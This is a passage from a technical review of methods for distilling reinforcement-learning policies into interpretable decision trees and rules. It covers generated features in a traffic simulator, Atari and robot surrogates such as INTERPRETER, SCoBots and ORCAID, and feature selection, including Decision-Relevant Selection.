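Bewley and colleagues don't use this loss to score the finished trees. They report plain fidelity, which they call accuracy.

### How pruning selects features

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the operations and the maximum depth, which fixes the candidate features.
2. Compute every candidate feature for every recorded state, and store the values with the action that the target took.
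3. Grow a tree on all the candidates, using the impurity above, until every leaf contains a single action.
4. Prune it into a sequence of smaller trees.
5. Pick one of these trees, whose remaining features become the feature set.

The greedy algorithm solves the joint problem only approximately, but an exact search would be infeasible. There are $2^{308}$, or about $5\times10^{92}$, subsets of the candidate features, and each would need its own best tree. The greedy algorithm only has to compare single splits. With 125,000 training cases, each feature has at most 124,999 useful thresholds, so there are no more than about 38 million splits to compare at the root, which a computer can do easily.

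The pruning step penalizes a tree for its number of leaves but not for its number of features. A tree with 20 leaves has 19 splits, and its penalty is the same whether those splits use 4 features or 19. Pruning shortens the feature list only because a smaller tree has fewer splits. Many of the 308 candidate features also carry nearly the same information, since the program builds them from the same few positions and speeds. A greedy algorithm may use one of them near the top of the tree and a similar one further down, so the surviving features are not necessarily the ones the target uses.

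Bewley and colleagues could check this because they knew the six true features. They plot how many features each tree uses along the pruning sequence, but when they discuss the results, they do not say how many of the six the trees kept. They judge the trees by fidelity and driving performance.

### Two target policies on five tracks

Eleven vehicles drive on each of five tracks, which differ in size and in how the roads join. All the vehicles follow the same policy and have to avoid one another. At every time step, each vehicle picks one of five acceleration levels, which sets its next speed to a value between zero and a maximum.

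One of the target policies is a rule-based decision tree with 39 leaves. Its six features include the vehicle's own speed, its distance to the next junction, and the separations and relative speeds of other vehicles approaching that junction. A surrogate tree with the right features could therefore copy this policy perfectly.

The other target, called the feedback policy here, uses a proportional controller that no finite tree can copy exactly. It shares some of the first target's logic but depends on more of the nearby vehicles.

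All the vehicles follow one policy, so each one supplies training examples. Bewley and colleagues rebalanced the data to give rare actions more weight, which left 125,000 examples. Rebalancing is sensible when a car holds its speed most of the time, but like VIPER's weighting, it can change which aliased states a tree gets wrong. A tree without junction features might make cars brake too often on open roads, whereas the same tree fitted to the original data would make them drive straight through junctions.

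For each target policy, Bewley and colleagues tested the unpruned tree and five pruned versions, all with access to the 308 candidates. They also trained four trees for comparison:

- a tree with only the six true features;
- a tree with a naive feature set, made up of the radius, angle, normal velocity and heading of nearby vehicles as seen from the car;
- a tree trained only on recordings from the smallest track;
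- a tree trained only on recordings from the largest track.

The naive set represents what someone without domain knowledge might think useful. It is a reasonable list, since it describes where the other cars are and how they are moving, and many people would list something similar if asked what a driver needs to watch. It does not include the car's own coordinates, so a tree could not make up for the missing junctions by memorising where they are.

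### Fidelity and failures

With the 308 candidates, even the most heavily pruned trees matched each target in more than 90% of test states on average, and the next smallest trees did so in more than 95%.

Giving the tree the six true features from the start helped only slightly. For the unpruned tree and the two lightest levels of pruning, the difference was less than 0.25 percentage points for both targets. Having to find 6 useful features among 308 therefore reduced fidelity very little. This is a little surprising for the feedback policy, which depends on more vehicles than the six features describe. If the extra vehicles had mattered much, the trees with 308 candidate features should have had higher fidelity. Either the extra vehicles seldom affected the action, or the trees could not use the information about them.

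The tree with the naive features did not reach the same fidelity. Bewley and colleagues attribute this to the lack of information about junctions.

Bewley and colleagues then put the trees in control of the vehicles for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 time steps and measured the mean time between failures. A failure was either a collision or a stall, where traffic came to a halt. Trees with the 308 candidate features did well at all but the heaviest level of pruning, averaging one or two failures for the rule-based policy and three or four for the feedback policy. Trees with the six true features did not do significantly better. They described the naive tree as "utterly unable to perform".

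The naive tree's collapse looks more striking given how many errors the other trees made without failing. A full episode with 11 vehicles involves 11,000 decisions. A tree with a fidelity of 95% would disagree with its target in about 550 of them if it made errors at the same rate while driving. Yet the trees at that level of pruning failed in only one or two of 100 episodes when they imitated the rule-based policy. Most of their errors must have been harmless, such as a slightly different acceleration or the right action one step late. The naive tree must have made more errors that cause crashes or jams. Errors at junctions would fit this explanation, since vehicles from different roads meet there.

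Higher fidelity did not always mean safer driving. Bewley later pointed out that the largest trees matched the target in over 99.9% of unseen states, but that medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. (The 99.9% must refer to the rule-based policy, since fidelity to the feedback policy levelled off at about 97.5%.) The original paper tentatively suggests that a tree with fewer leaves drives more smoothly because it changes its acceleration less often. Part of the difference could also be chance, since there were so few failures to count. Bewley uses the result to criticise earlier work, including his own, for training trees on fidelity and then judging them by how well they drive.

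The tree trained on the largest track did well on the other tracks, while the one trained on the smallest track did badly, both in fidelity and in driving. Bewley and colleagues think that the smallest track offers too little variety in how vehicles are arranged. That seems likely, but if raw positions were among the candidate features, the tree could instead have learned where the junctions lie on that one track, which would be useless anywhere else. The success of the tree from the largest track is some evidence against this, since it could have memorised positions too. Checking which features the two trees use would settle the matter.

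Bewley and colleagues trained and tested the main trees on the same five tracks, so they never tested those trees on an unfamiliar layout. The only evidence that a tree built from these features can work on new roads comes from the one trained on the largest track.

### Whether the missing junctions caused the failure

The rule-based policy uses the distance to the next junction, which no combination of the naive features gives exactly, so some loss of fidelity was to be expected when junctions were left out. But the naive set also differs from the true features in several other ways, any of which could have contributed to the loss.

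One difference is that the target policy uses the car's own speed, while the naive set, as Bewley and colleagues describe it, covers only nearby vehicles. The naive set might therefore alias two cars in identical surroundings, one nearly stationary and the other at full speed, even on a road without junctions.

The naive set also locates other vehicles by straight-line distance and angle, while the true features are computed from positions on the track. Where the road bends back on itself, a vehicle 10 metres away across the grass may be 200 metres away by road. The naive features would give the tree a dangerously small distance for this vehicle, although the target policy would ignore it. The two sets may also describe different vehicles, because the true features concern those approaching the same junction, which are not necessarily the nearest.

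The form of the features may also cause part of the shortfall. It takes trigonometry to tell from a vehicle's distance, angle and heading whether it is on a collision course, and a small tree can only approximate this crudely.

One of the naive features, the heading of nearby vehicles, could have partly compensated for the missing junctions, because a nearby vehicle pointing in a different direction is often on a road that is about to join.

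Two extra trees would have helped considerably to separate these explanations. One would use the naive set plus the distance to the next junction, and the other would use the true six features without that distance. If adding the distance brought the naive tree close to the others, and removing it from the true set made that tree worse by a similar amount, the missing junctions would be the main cause. If the naive tree still performed poorly, the cause would mostly be the speed or the coordinates. Bewley and colleagues ran neither test, though both would have needed only the existing recordings and a few more features. They also report fidelity by track, which does not show whether the errors happened near junctions.

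The experiment shows that a reasonable-looking feature list can produce a surrogate that drives terribly, but not how much of the bad driving was due to leaving out junctions. This finding also depends heavily on the comparison with better trees. A researcher with only the naive tree would have seen a single fidelity score, with no way of knowing what a better list could achieve. They could easily have attributed the shortfall to the limits of decision trees, as Bewley and colleagues do for the missing 2.5% with the feedback policy.

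### Candidates that include the answer

Bewley and colleagues chose the eight operations so that the program could generate all six true features. The near-perfect result for the 308 candidates therefore shows only that a tree can pick out useful features when they are known to be available. The experiment did not test whether the method would find a feature that its designers had not thought of.

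In the table of operations, only fj leads from a vehicle to a junction, while twin switches between the two positions of a junction that the program has already found. Without fj, the program could not generate any feature involving junctions, at any depth. It would still produce a long list of separations and relative speeds that would look thorough, but no tree built from that list could distinguish an approaching junction from open road using information about the junction itself. A researcher who forgot about junctions when writing a feature list by hand could just as easily forget fj.

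Even so, listing operations is easier than listing features. Someone who remembers to include junctions automatically gets the distance to the next one, the gap to the vehicle approaching on the other road, and the difference between the two vehicles' distances. The method keeps people from overlooking such combinations, but they still have to remember each kind of object themselves.

The rule-based policy was also unusually easy for a surrogate to imitate, because it was itself a small decision tree over a few meaningful quantities. A policy trained by reinforcement learning may respond smoothly to many quantities at once, including some that no short chain of operations can express. There would also be no list of true features to compare with, so low fidelity would be much harder to interpret.

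Later work by the same group suggests how feature selection can go wrong even when the right features are available. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) used trees to model a reward function, the rule that scores an agent's behaviour, instead of a policy. The trees learned from comparisons between pairs of simulated flights, and a known formula decided which flight was better. In a task where one aircraft had to chase another, the formula used four features: the distance between the aircraft, the line-of-sight error, the roll angle, and whether the altitude was below 50.

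The best tree for this task had 17 leaves and used all four features. It found the altitude threshold of 50 exactly, but not the ideal distance of 20, since the lowest distance in any of its rules was 43.3. It also used features that do not appear in the formula, which Bewley and colleagues describe as a sign of causal confusion. Agents trained with this tree still scored slightly better under the true formula than agents trained with the formula itself, so a partly wrong feature list did not prevent an excellent score. The traffic experiment could have had a similar problem, which fidelity and failures would not reveal.

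The aircraft work also kept the traffic experiment's other convenience. In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, a further study of the same three flying tasks, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) call the choice of features "crucial". They defined 30 features by hand with the help of engineers, and these included every feature in the true formulas.

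### The promised test on a learned policy

At the end of the traffic paper, Bewley and colleagues said they were applying the method to a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but they went on to publish different work.

In *TRIPLETREE*, Bewley and Lawry (2020) fit a tree to a learned policy, a neural network that lands a simulated spacecraft. They used the eight numbers with which the simulator already describes the lander, and did not generate any features. These numbers are its horizontal and vertical position and velocity, its angle and rate of rotation, and whether each of its two legs is touching the ground. They say that they bypass the problem of finding a representation, and refer readers to the traffic paper for it.

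The tree has 450 leaves and was fitted to 100,000 observations. It predicts the lander's action, its expected return and how its state will change. It revealed a flaw that the policy's high reward had hidden. The lander approaches the landing zone less directly from the right than from the left, sometimes misses it, and then has to shuffle along the ground to reach it. It also overshoots when correcting a tilt to one side but not to the other.

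This is a good example of what a surrogate can reveal about a learned policy, but we can learn little from it about missing features. The simulator gives the agent only the eight numbers as its state, so the tree had access to everything the policy could respond to. An incomplete feature list therefore cannot explain why the tree's prediction errors did not fall close to zero. The more likely explanation is that a tree with a limited number of leaves can only approximate smoothly varying engine power.

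*Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2022) also studies learned agents, but to see how their behaviour changes during training. In one example, the authors divided a maze into 12 regions by splitting on its two coordinates, and compared how an agent moved between the regions over 750 episodes. As in the lander study, the splits use the state dimensions as the simulator provides them.

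Bewley's January 2024 doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents*, brings this line of research together. Its abstract covers trees for policies, expected returns, changes during learning and reward functions, but doesn't mention generated features or the traffic simulator. The abstract lists multi-agent systems, a category that includes the traffic simulator, among the subjects for future work.

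## Generating features automatically for game and robot policies

Bewley and colleagues knew which features their traffic policy used, so they could choose eight operations that could generate all of them. Nobody knows which features a neural network uses after it has learned to play a video game or control a simulated robot. For these policies, several methods use a fixed procedure to combine whatever quantities the environment provides. This can put existing information into a form that a small tree can use, but it can't add information that those quantities lack.

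### Subtracting features from one another

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse et al., 2024) introduces INTERPRETER, a method that generates only one kind of feature, the difference between two existing ones. In Pong, subtracting the height of the ball from the height of the player's paddle gives the distance the paddle has to move. Subtracting the paddle's previous height from its current one gives its speed. Like the gap minus the speed in the driving example, such a feature can replace a staircase of ordinary splits. A tree that splits on combinations of features is called an oblique tree.

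For Atari games, the starting features come from a tool that Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) describe in *OCAtari*. It reads the game's 128 bytes of memory and produces an object-centric state, which is a list of the objects on the screen with their positions and other properties. INTERPRETER then works as follows:

1. Drop every feature that never changes.
2. Let the target policy play for 10,000 steps, and record the states and its actions.
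3. Add the difference between every pair of remaining features.
4. Fit a tree with a fixed maximum number of leaves.
5. Improve the tree with further rounds of DAgger, each adding 10,000 steps.
6. After ten rounds, keep the tree that earns the highest return.
7. Translate this tree into a short Python program of if-else statements, and merge redundant branches.

With $p$ features there are $p(p-1)/2$ pairs, so the number of candidate features is

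$$p + \frac{p(p-1)}{2} = \frac{p(p+1)}{2}.$$

Suppose a Pong state gives the horizontal and vertical positions of the ball and both paddles, now and one frame earlier. These 12 features have 66 pairwise differences, for a total of 78 candidate features. But the paddles only move up and down, so their four horizontal positions never change. Removing these leaves 8 features and 28 differences, or 36 candidates.

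The reduction is much larger in games with many objects. In the submarine game Seaquest, dropping constants cuts the list from 172 features to 54, and the number of candidates from 14,878 to 1,485. At 8 bytes per number, storing the candidates for 100,000 recorded steps would take about 12 gigabytes with the full list and 1.2 with the short one. Kohler and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop processor, and without this step the program ran out of memory on the games with the longest lists, such as Seaquest, Kangaroo and Space Invaders. They scored these failures as random play, so the large gain they report from dropping constants comes at least partly from runs that never finished. It doesn't show whether trees select better features from a shorter list.

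### Results on Atari games and simulated robots

On the eight Atari games Kohler and colleagues tested, no tree restricted to single features came close to the return of its target policy, even with many nodes. When trees could use differences between features, those with 64 nodes matched or beat the target on six of the eight games, and those with only 16 nodes beat it on Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders. Each difference can be computed from two features the tree already had, so the improvement came from the form of the features, not from new information.

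Better features may also have made the choice of training method less important. Bastani and colleagues' trees for Pong needed about a tenth as many nodes when they weighted the states by how much the choice of action mattered. On the Atari version of Pong, Kohler and colleagues found that trees of a given size did about equally well with and without the weighting. They suggest the oblique splits, poorly estimated action values, and the way they limited tree size as possible reasons.

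All these comparisons use return, so they leave open how often the trees choose the same actions as the networks.

INTERPRETER failed on Tennis, where no tree of up to 64 nodes matched the target policy. Kohler and colleagues noticed that the target plays differently above and below the net. They fitted one 32-node tree for each side and switched between them by testing whether the player's vertical position minus the opponent's was above zero. The combined program did better than a single 64-node tree. This test is a pairwise difference, so it was already among the candidates. The greedy algorithm could have put it at the root but did not, probably because the split improves the fit only after further splits below it. At least part of the failure therefore lay in the search, not the features.

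The method also failed on two simulated robots, the two-legged Walker2d and the one-legged Hopper, although it matched the targets for HalfCheetah and Swimmer. Missing information can't explain the failures, because the network and the tree both receive the short list of numbers that the simulator uses to describe each robot. A more likely cause is that each leaf of the tree outputs fixed forces, while the network adjusts them smoothly. Hopper and Walker2d can fall over, which ends the episode, so small errors in force may harm their performance more than that of the other two robots.

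Differences are harder to read when they combine unrelated quantities. INTERPRETER can subtract any feature from any other, whereas Bewley and colleagues' operations accept only inputs of the right type. One test in INTERPRETER's Seaquest program subtracts a submarine's previous horizontal position from a shark's height. Another program reproduces a human expert's decisions about fertilising maize with 100% accuracy. Kohler and colleagues describe the expert's rule as fixed doses at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting, but the program's tests involve nitrogen minus the number of days since planting and nitrogen minus the weight of the grain, so a reader would hardly guess that the expert fertilises on fixed days.

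In a small study, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated policies from four methods, and INTERPRETER's program scored highest for being understandable and trustworthy. However, all the policies were for Pong, a game with three moving objects, where most of the differences in the program have an obvious meaning.

Longer feature lists generally make readable policies harder to find. In their 2025 evaluation of small policies, Kohler and colleagues used seven attributes of each environment to predict how readable the policies would be. The number of state features was the best predictor, with 81% of the total importance for the time needed to compute an action and 36% for the size of the program. These percentages are rough because the study covered only 16 environments, but they suggest a drawback to adding candidate features and leaving the tree to choose among them. None of the surrogates,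 which included oblique trees, reached the score the study had set for solving Seaquest.

### Removing relational features from trees and networks

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) tests more directly what relational features contribute. Its agents, called SCoBots, receive an object-centric state from OCAtari. A set of functions computes relational features from this state, such as the distance between two objects, an object's speed, or the point where a ball's path will cross a player's line. A small neural network learns to play from these features, and VIPER turns the network into a decision tree.

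In this design, the target policy and the tree take exactly the same features as input. If the tree plays worse than the network, the cause therefore can't be information missing from the feature list, as it could be if the network took the screen as input.

When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relational features and kept only the properties of single objects, the trees got worse on six of nine games, while the networks got noticeably worse only on Seaquest. A network can compute the distance between two positions in its hidden layers, but a tree needs many splits just to approximate it. So on most of these games, the remaining features still contained the information, but a tree could not express the rule with them.

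The Seaquest result is puzzling. The networks performed worse there even though the removed features could all be computed from those that remained, perhaps because learning was harder without them. But a table in the same paper lists the features that people kept for each game, and for Seaquest they kept no relations. Agents with this shorter list scored 2,411 on average, against 1,055 with the full list. The ablation may have started from a different list. Either way, with three training runs per agent, the Seaquest result is weak evidence about relational features.

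People chose the functions and decided which ones to use for each game, and those decisions can also go wrong by removing information. For Boxing, the shortened list contained positions and distances but no previous positions or speeds. These features can't distinguish an approaching opponent from a retreating one, though they look adequate for a game about getting close enough to punch. The average score fell from 97.1 with the full list to 69.0 with the shortened one.

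Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, trained similar agents and converted their networks into sets of if-then rules. The table gives average scores for networks with two hidden layers and exact object positions as input.

| Game | Policy | Full feature list | Shortened list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | network | 17.4 | 19.0 |
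| Pong | rules | 4.8 | 15.0 |
| Boxing | network | 93.0 | 78.8 |
| Boxing | rules | 91.2 | 67.2 |

In Pong, shortening the list made little difference to the network but helped the rules a great deal, which suggests that only unneeded features were removed. In Boxing, both the network and the rules got worse, which suggests that the shorter list had lost useful information. That conclusion is tentative because Grandien and colleagues tested each agent for only five episodes and trained a new network for each list.

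### Weighted sums and evolved formulas

INTERPRETER gives both features in a difference the same weight. *ORCAID*, by Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), lets each split use a weighted sum of several features, with weights fitted to the data. It also replaces the fixed action in each leaf with a linear formula, so the action can vary smoothly within a leaf. The proportional controller in the traffic experiment is one such formula.

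To score a split, ORCAID fits a linear formula to the target's actions on each side and averages the squared errors, weighted by the number of cases. A good split therefore leaves two groups that are each easy to describe with a linear formula, even if the actions within them differ widely. The program can't try every possible set of feature weights because there are infinitely many. It first compresses the features into fewer combined dimensions. Then it picks random sets of recorded states, draws a flat boundary through each set, and keeps the best boundary. If the error is still too large, an evolutionary search adjusts the weights. Finally, the program drops features that contribute little to the formulas and merges neighbouring regions that one formula can cover.

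For the Mountain Car task, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the result is two rules. In one region the force is $0.8x + 0.4$, and in the other it is $0.6x - 0.5v - 0.9$, where $x$ is the car's position and $v$ its velocity. These rules earn the same return as the original network.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared ORCAID with ordinary trees and two other rule-based methods on nine control tasks, including Hopper and HalfCheetah. ORCAID's returns were generally at least as good as those of the other methods, usually with smaller models, and it usually followed the target's actions more closely than ordinary trees did. On HalfCheetah, a rule-learning program called Cubist did slightly better, though the difference was within the margin of error. ORCAID's search is slow, taking about 30 minutes on HalfCheetah compared with 15 seconds for an ordinary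 tree.

It is unclear whether people find weighted sums readable, because no people have rated the rules yet. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues instead counted the numbers in a model and had six language models judge the explanations. All six preferred ORCAID to ordinary trees on seven of the nine tasks, and they were evenly split on the other two. As with nitrogen minus days, a weighted sum of a position and a velocity may have no name that an engineer would recognise.

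Genetic programming can produce a wider range of formulas. It starts with a population of random formulas built from the state's numbers and a few operations, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger of two values. It scores each formula, keeps the better ones, and creates new ones by swapping parts between them or changing them at random. Unlike a weighted sum, an evolved formula can multiply a distance by a speed. Hein, Udluft and Runkler used this approach in 2018 to find readable policies for tasks with continuous states and actions. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe the results as programs without loops and note that the tasks were simpler than their own.

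Loops would help in games with many similar objects. To check whether any missile is within 10 pixels of the player, a tree with pairwise differences needs separate tests for each missile. Kohler and colleagues suggest using evolutionary search to add loops to INTERPRETER.

Someone still has to choose the operations for genetic programming, just as Kohler's group chose subtraction and Delfosse's group chose distance and speed. ORCAID needs the fewest such choices because it uses only weighted sums of the environment's own features. On its nine tasks, the simulator supplies these features, and they describe the moving parts completely. They don't include the shape of the valley in Mountain Car, but that shape never changes, so the numbers in the two rules can reflect it.

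### Ladders, walls and other structural facts

INTERPRETER's first step removes features that never change, which often include structural facts about the game. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to rescue her joey, it deletes the ladders' coordinates. Kohler and colleagues justify this by noting that the tree can build constants into its thresholds. If a ladder stands at horizontal position 132, the tree can learn a rule to climb when the kangaroo is between 128 and 136.

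This tree works only while the layout stays the same, like the surrogate car that brakes at a fixed point along the road. But here an automatic step removed information that was on the list. What the step removes depends on the recordings. If every recording of the self-driving car came from one road network, the junctions' positions would never change, and INTERPRETER would delete them even if a researcher had included them.

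Deleting constants can also make rules longer when the layout is fixed. Suppose a floor has three ladders, and the kangaroo should climb when it is within 4 pixels of any of them. A tree that uses only the kangaroo's position needs six thresholds, but it would need just one if it had the distance to the nearest ladder. INTERPRETER couldn't generate that feature even if it kept the ladder coordinates, because subtraction gives the distance to each ladder but doesn't pick out the smallest.

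Automatically generated features can omit facts about a game's structure. Delfosse and colleagues designed OCAtari around small objects that the player can interact with, and treated mazes and walls as background. They acknowledge that this causes problems in Ms. Pac-Man, where the player has to navigate a maze. The game's memory contains no description of the maze, so their method of reading objects from memory can't recover it. They considered hard-coding the maze but hadn't found a suitable way to represent it.

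Delfosse and colleagues tested OCAtari by comparing the objects it reads from memory with objects found by their colours on the screen. The two lists agreed well for Ms. Pac-Man, with a score of 87.4 out of 100, but neither list includes the maze, so its absence does not lower the score.

A tree built from this list could test whether a ghost is 10 pixels to the left but not whether there is a wall in between. In a maze that never changed, the player's coordinates would in principle determine where the walls are, but a tree would need many thresholds to represent them. Delfosse and colleagues did not include Ms. Pac-Man among the nine games for SCoBots, and they name mazes and platforms as a limitation of their object lists. Kohler and colleagues give the same example and add that a Seaquest agent can't respond to its oxygen level if the list leaves out the oxygen bar.

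Extracting objects from pixels with a neural network doesn't solve the problem by itself. The network that Grandien and colleagues used divides the image into objects and background, and only the objects go on to the agent. Its training also uses motion to locate objects, and the researchers restricted detection to the areas where each game's moving objects appear, so a wall that never moves would end up in the background. The network also misidentified moving objects, often mistaking trees for the player in Skiing.

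*JAXtari*, a more recent tool by Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), makes it easier to add structural facts because it rewrites Atari games, including Ms. Pac-Man, in readable code. The code that moves the player must account for walls, so a researcher could use it to compute whether the way left is blocked or how long the path to the nearest ghost is. The standard object list gives the properties of on-screen objects but omits internal variables such as timers. Whoever writes the list for a game decides whether a stretch of wall counts as an object.

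JAXtari also lets researchers move the ladders in Kangaroo. Earlier tools could only change values in the game's memory, and the ladder positions are not stored there. A researcher could fit one tree with ladder coordinates and one without, move a ladder, and compare both trees with the network. The network might well fail to adapt, since Delfosse and colleagues found that networks trained on the original games usually scored worse on modified versions, even when the changes made the game easier. If the network keeps steering the player to the ladder's old position, the tree without ladder coordinates, which uses fixed thresholds, is the faithful one.

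### Features written by language models

A language model could write features as short pieces of code, such as a function that returns the distance to the nearest ladder. It could also suggest structural facts that a researcher had forgotten, since its training data may include the game's manual. The JAXtari developers used language models to check their new versions of the games. One model read the documentation and original manuals and wrote a specification of each game, covering how objects move and collide and how the player scores. A second model compared the code with this specification and flagged anything missing or unnecessary. Human experts then played the original and new versions side by side. A similar procedure could check whether an object list leaves out walls or ladders.

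The code for a feature still needs data. A function that computes the distance to the nearest ladder has to either read the ladder positions from the state or contain them as constants. If they are constants, the function will be wrong as soon as the layout changes.

Language models have other roles in the work on Atari games. Kohler and colleagues list SCoBots among the methods that need a language model to define the search space. But Delfosse and colleagues describe SCoBots as using a predefined set of functions that users can edit, and they connect language models with reward design. Another method, INSIGHT, fits equations to a policy and uses a language model to explain them. Kohler and colleagues object that such an explanation may come from information about the game that the language model learned in training, not from the equations.

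The same objection applies to features. Delfosse and colleagues found that trained agents in Kangaroo tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, which earns more points than rescuing the joey. A surrogate for such an agent needs the monkeys' positions as features, and information about the ladders would add little. A language model asked what matters in the game would probably suggest the distance to the joey and to the nearest ladder, because the manual describes a rescue.

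## Selecting a small set from many candidates

A program or a language model can produce hundreds of candidate features, but people can only follow a surrogate that uses a few of them. There are too many possible subsets to try them all. Raman and colleagues had to pick 11 features from 44 in a grid world called MiniGrid, which allows about 7.7 billion subsets, and 57 from 228 in Pong, which allows about $10^{54}$.

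Shortening the list of candidate features is hard because a feature's usefulness depends on which others are chosen. In MiniGrid, for example, the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, and the door's location is useful only if the agent can get the key first.

### Features that matter only together

Suppose a corridor has a door at one end and a key at the other. An agent with the key walks to the door, and an agent without it walks to the key. The door can be on the left or the right, the agent may or may not have the key, and all four combinations are equally common.

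| Door | Has the key | Action |
|---|---|---|
| left | yes | go left |
| right | yes | go right |
| left | no | go right |
| right | no | go left |

Suppose an agent's action depends on where the door is and whether the agent has the key. Either feature alone predicts the action in 50% of cases, which is no better than guessing, but together they predict it every time. A third feature, whether the agent is in the left half of the corridor, predicts the action in 60% of cases. A method that ranks features one at a time puts this third feature first and the two that determine the action last. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, give the general version of this example, known as the XOR problem, and warn that filtering out weak features before looking at combinations can discard valuable ones.

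A greedy decision tree makes the same mistake at its first split. Splitting on the door or the key leaves the Gini impurity at 0.5, while splitting on the agent's position lowers it to 0.48. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) shows that on XOR data, a chance imbalance in the sample can make a noise feature look better than either relevant feature, while a search that looks two splits ahead can find the relevant pair. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) proves that a greedy tree can have close to 50% accuracy on a problem where a tree with lookahead gets close to 100%. Its method tries each possible first split, completes the tree greedily, and compares the results. This works in the door and key example because the door becomes very informative once the tree has split on the key.

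Ranking can also select redundant features. If the candidates include the distance to the next junction in both metres and feet, both get the same high score. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead scores each feature by its relevance minus its average overlap with the features already chosen. This removes duplicates, but the door's relevance is still zero.

Guyon and Elisseeff describe two step-by-step search methods. Forward selection starts with no features and adds the most helpful one at each step, while backward elimination starts with all of them and removes the least helpful. Forward selection gains little from adding the door or the key first, since neither helps alone. Backward elimination keeps both, because removing either one from the full list lowers accuracy from 100% to about 60%. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) states that forward selection is provably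 near-optimal if each item adds less as the selection grows, but loses that guarantee when an item can explain more alongside another than alone.

### Decision-Relevant Selection

Raman and colleagues' method, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), judges a whole set of features at once. The features are concepts, yes-or-no statements such as "the ball is moving left". DRS looks for the $k$ concepts that best tell apart states in which the same action has different consequences. It measures the distance between two states by the action whose value differs most:

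$$D(s,s') = \max_a |Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)|.$$

The abstraction error of a set of concepts is the largest distance between any two states that the set merges. This error is the $\varepsilon$ in Abel and colleagues' bound on lost return.

Raman and colleagues illustrate the idea with four states in a loop. The agent can stay or move one step left or right, and it earns 1 per step in states 1 and 3 and nothing in states 2 and 4. It can use only one of two concepts, "the state is even" or "the state is divisible by 3". Their numbers match a discount factor of 0.9.

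With the first concept, the agent stays in odd states and moves in even ones. Staying in an odd state forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Starting from an even state is worth 9, because the agent needs one step to reach an odd one. The average over the four starting states is 9.5.

With the second concept, the agent recognises only state 3. The other three states look alike, so it must do the same thing in all of them, and its best choice is to keep moving in one direction until it reaches state 3. If it moves right, state 2 is worth 9, state 1 is worth 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1, and state 4 is worth 0.9 + 0.729 × 10 = 8.19. State 3 is worth 10, so the average across the four states is 9.07, which the paper rounds to 9.1. The agent loses value because it leaves state 1, where it could have stayed and collected rewards.

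The distances lead to the same choice. Staying is worth 10 in state 1 and 8.1 in state 2, while moving is worth 9.1 in state 1 and 9 in state 2, so the distance between the two states is 1.9. The first concept merges state 1 with state 3 and state 2 with state 4. The states in each pair have identical values, so its abstraction error is 0. The second concept merges states 1 and 2, so its error is 1.9.

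To choose among many concepts, DRS solves an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables are whole numbers. Let $x_j$ be 1 if concept $j$ is kept and 0 otherwise, and let $Y_{s,s'}$ be 1 if the pair of states $s$ and $s'$ counts as separated. DRS minimises the total distance of the pairs left together,

$$\sum_{s,s'} D(s,s')\,(1 - Y_{s,s'}),$$

under four constraints:

- At most $k$ concepts are kept: $\sum_j x_j \le k$.
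- A pair counts as separated only if the two states differ on at least one kept concept: $Y_{s,s'} \le \sum_j x_j\,\mathbf{1}[c_j(s) \ne c_j(s')]$.
- A pair counts as separated only if every pair with a larger distance does too: $Y_{s,s'} \le Y_{t,t'}$ whenever $D(s,s') < D(t,t')$. This is the ordering constraint.
- Of the pairs in which the policy takes different actions, at least a share $\rho$ must count as separated. This is the action constraint.

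In the four-state example, "even" leaves only pairs with distance 0 together, for a total distance of 0. "Divisible by 3" leaves states 1, 2 and 4 together, for a total distance of 3.8.

Counting pairs lets DRS recognise features that matter only together. In the corridor, the door separates half of the pairs that need different actions, the key separates the other half, and together they separate them all. The agent's position separates 52% alone and 76% with the door, assuming position is otherwise unrelated to the door and the key. The best pair is therefore the door and the key, even though each looks useless in a ranking by accuracy.

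Finding the best set of concepts is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Raman and colleagues prove this by showing that a fast algorithm for it would quickly solve the maximum coverage problem, in which one picks $k$ sets to cover items with the greatest total weight. They turn each item into two states, one where going left earns the item's weight and one where going right does. Each set becomes a concept that distinguishes the two states of every item in the set. A policy earns an item's full weight if it can distinguish the two states and half on average if it can't, so the best $k$ concepts correspond to the best $k$ sets.

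In practice the integer program is manageable because states with the same answers to every candidate concept can be treated as one. In 200,000 steps of Pong, the agent encountered only 1,951 different combinations of answers. DRS took less than ten minutes in every environment, whereas training a policy can take hours.

### Noisy concept detectors

When an agent sees only images, a neural network has to detect the concepts, and it makes mistakes. If a detector is right with probability $\delta$, independently in each state, then two states that truly differ on its concept still appear different with probability

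$$\delta^2 + (1-\delta)^2,$$

since the detector must be right about both or wrong about both. At 95% accuracy this is 0.905, and at 85% it is 0.745.

A variant called DRS-log replaces the yes-or-no separation of a pair with the probability that at least one kept concept separates it despite detector errors. If two concepts have 85% detectors, each fails to separate the pair with probability 0.255, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.255² ≈ 0.93. Keeping a second concept as a backup can therefore improve the DRS-log objective, even where ordinary DRS would treat that concept as a duplicate. The name comes from taking logarithms, which turns the product of failure probabilities into a sum that a solver can handle.

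The variant assumes that errors occur at random. If an adversary could choose where they occur, one wrong answer per concept could merge the two most different states, and no selection method could prevent this.

### Experiments in five environments

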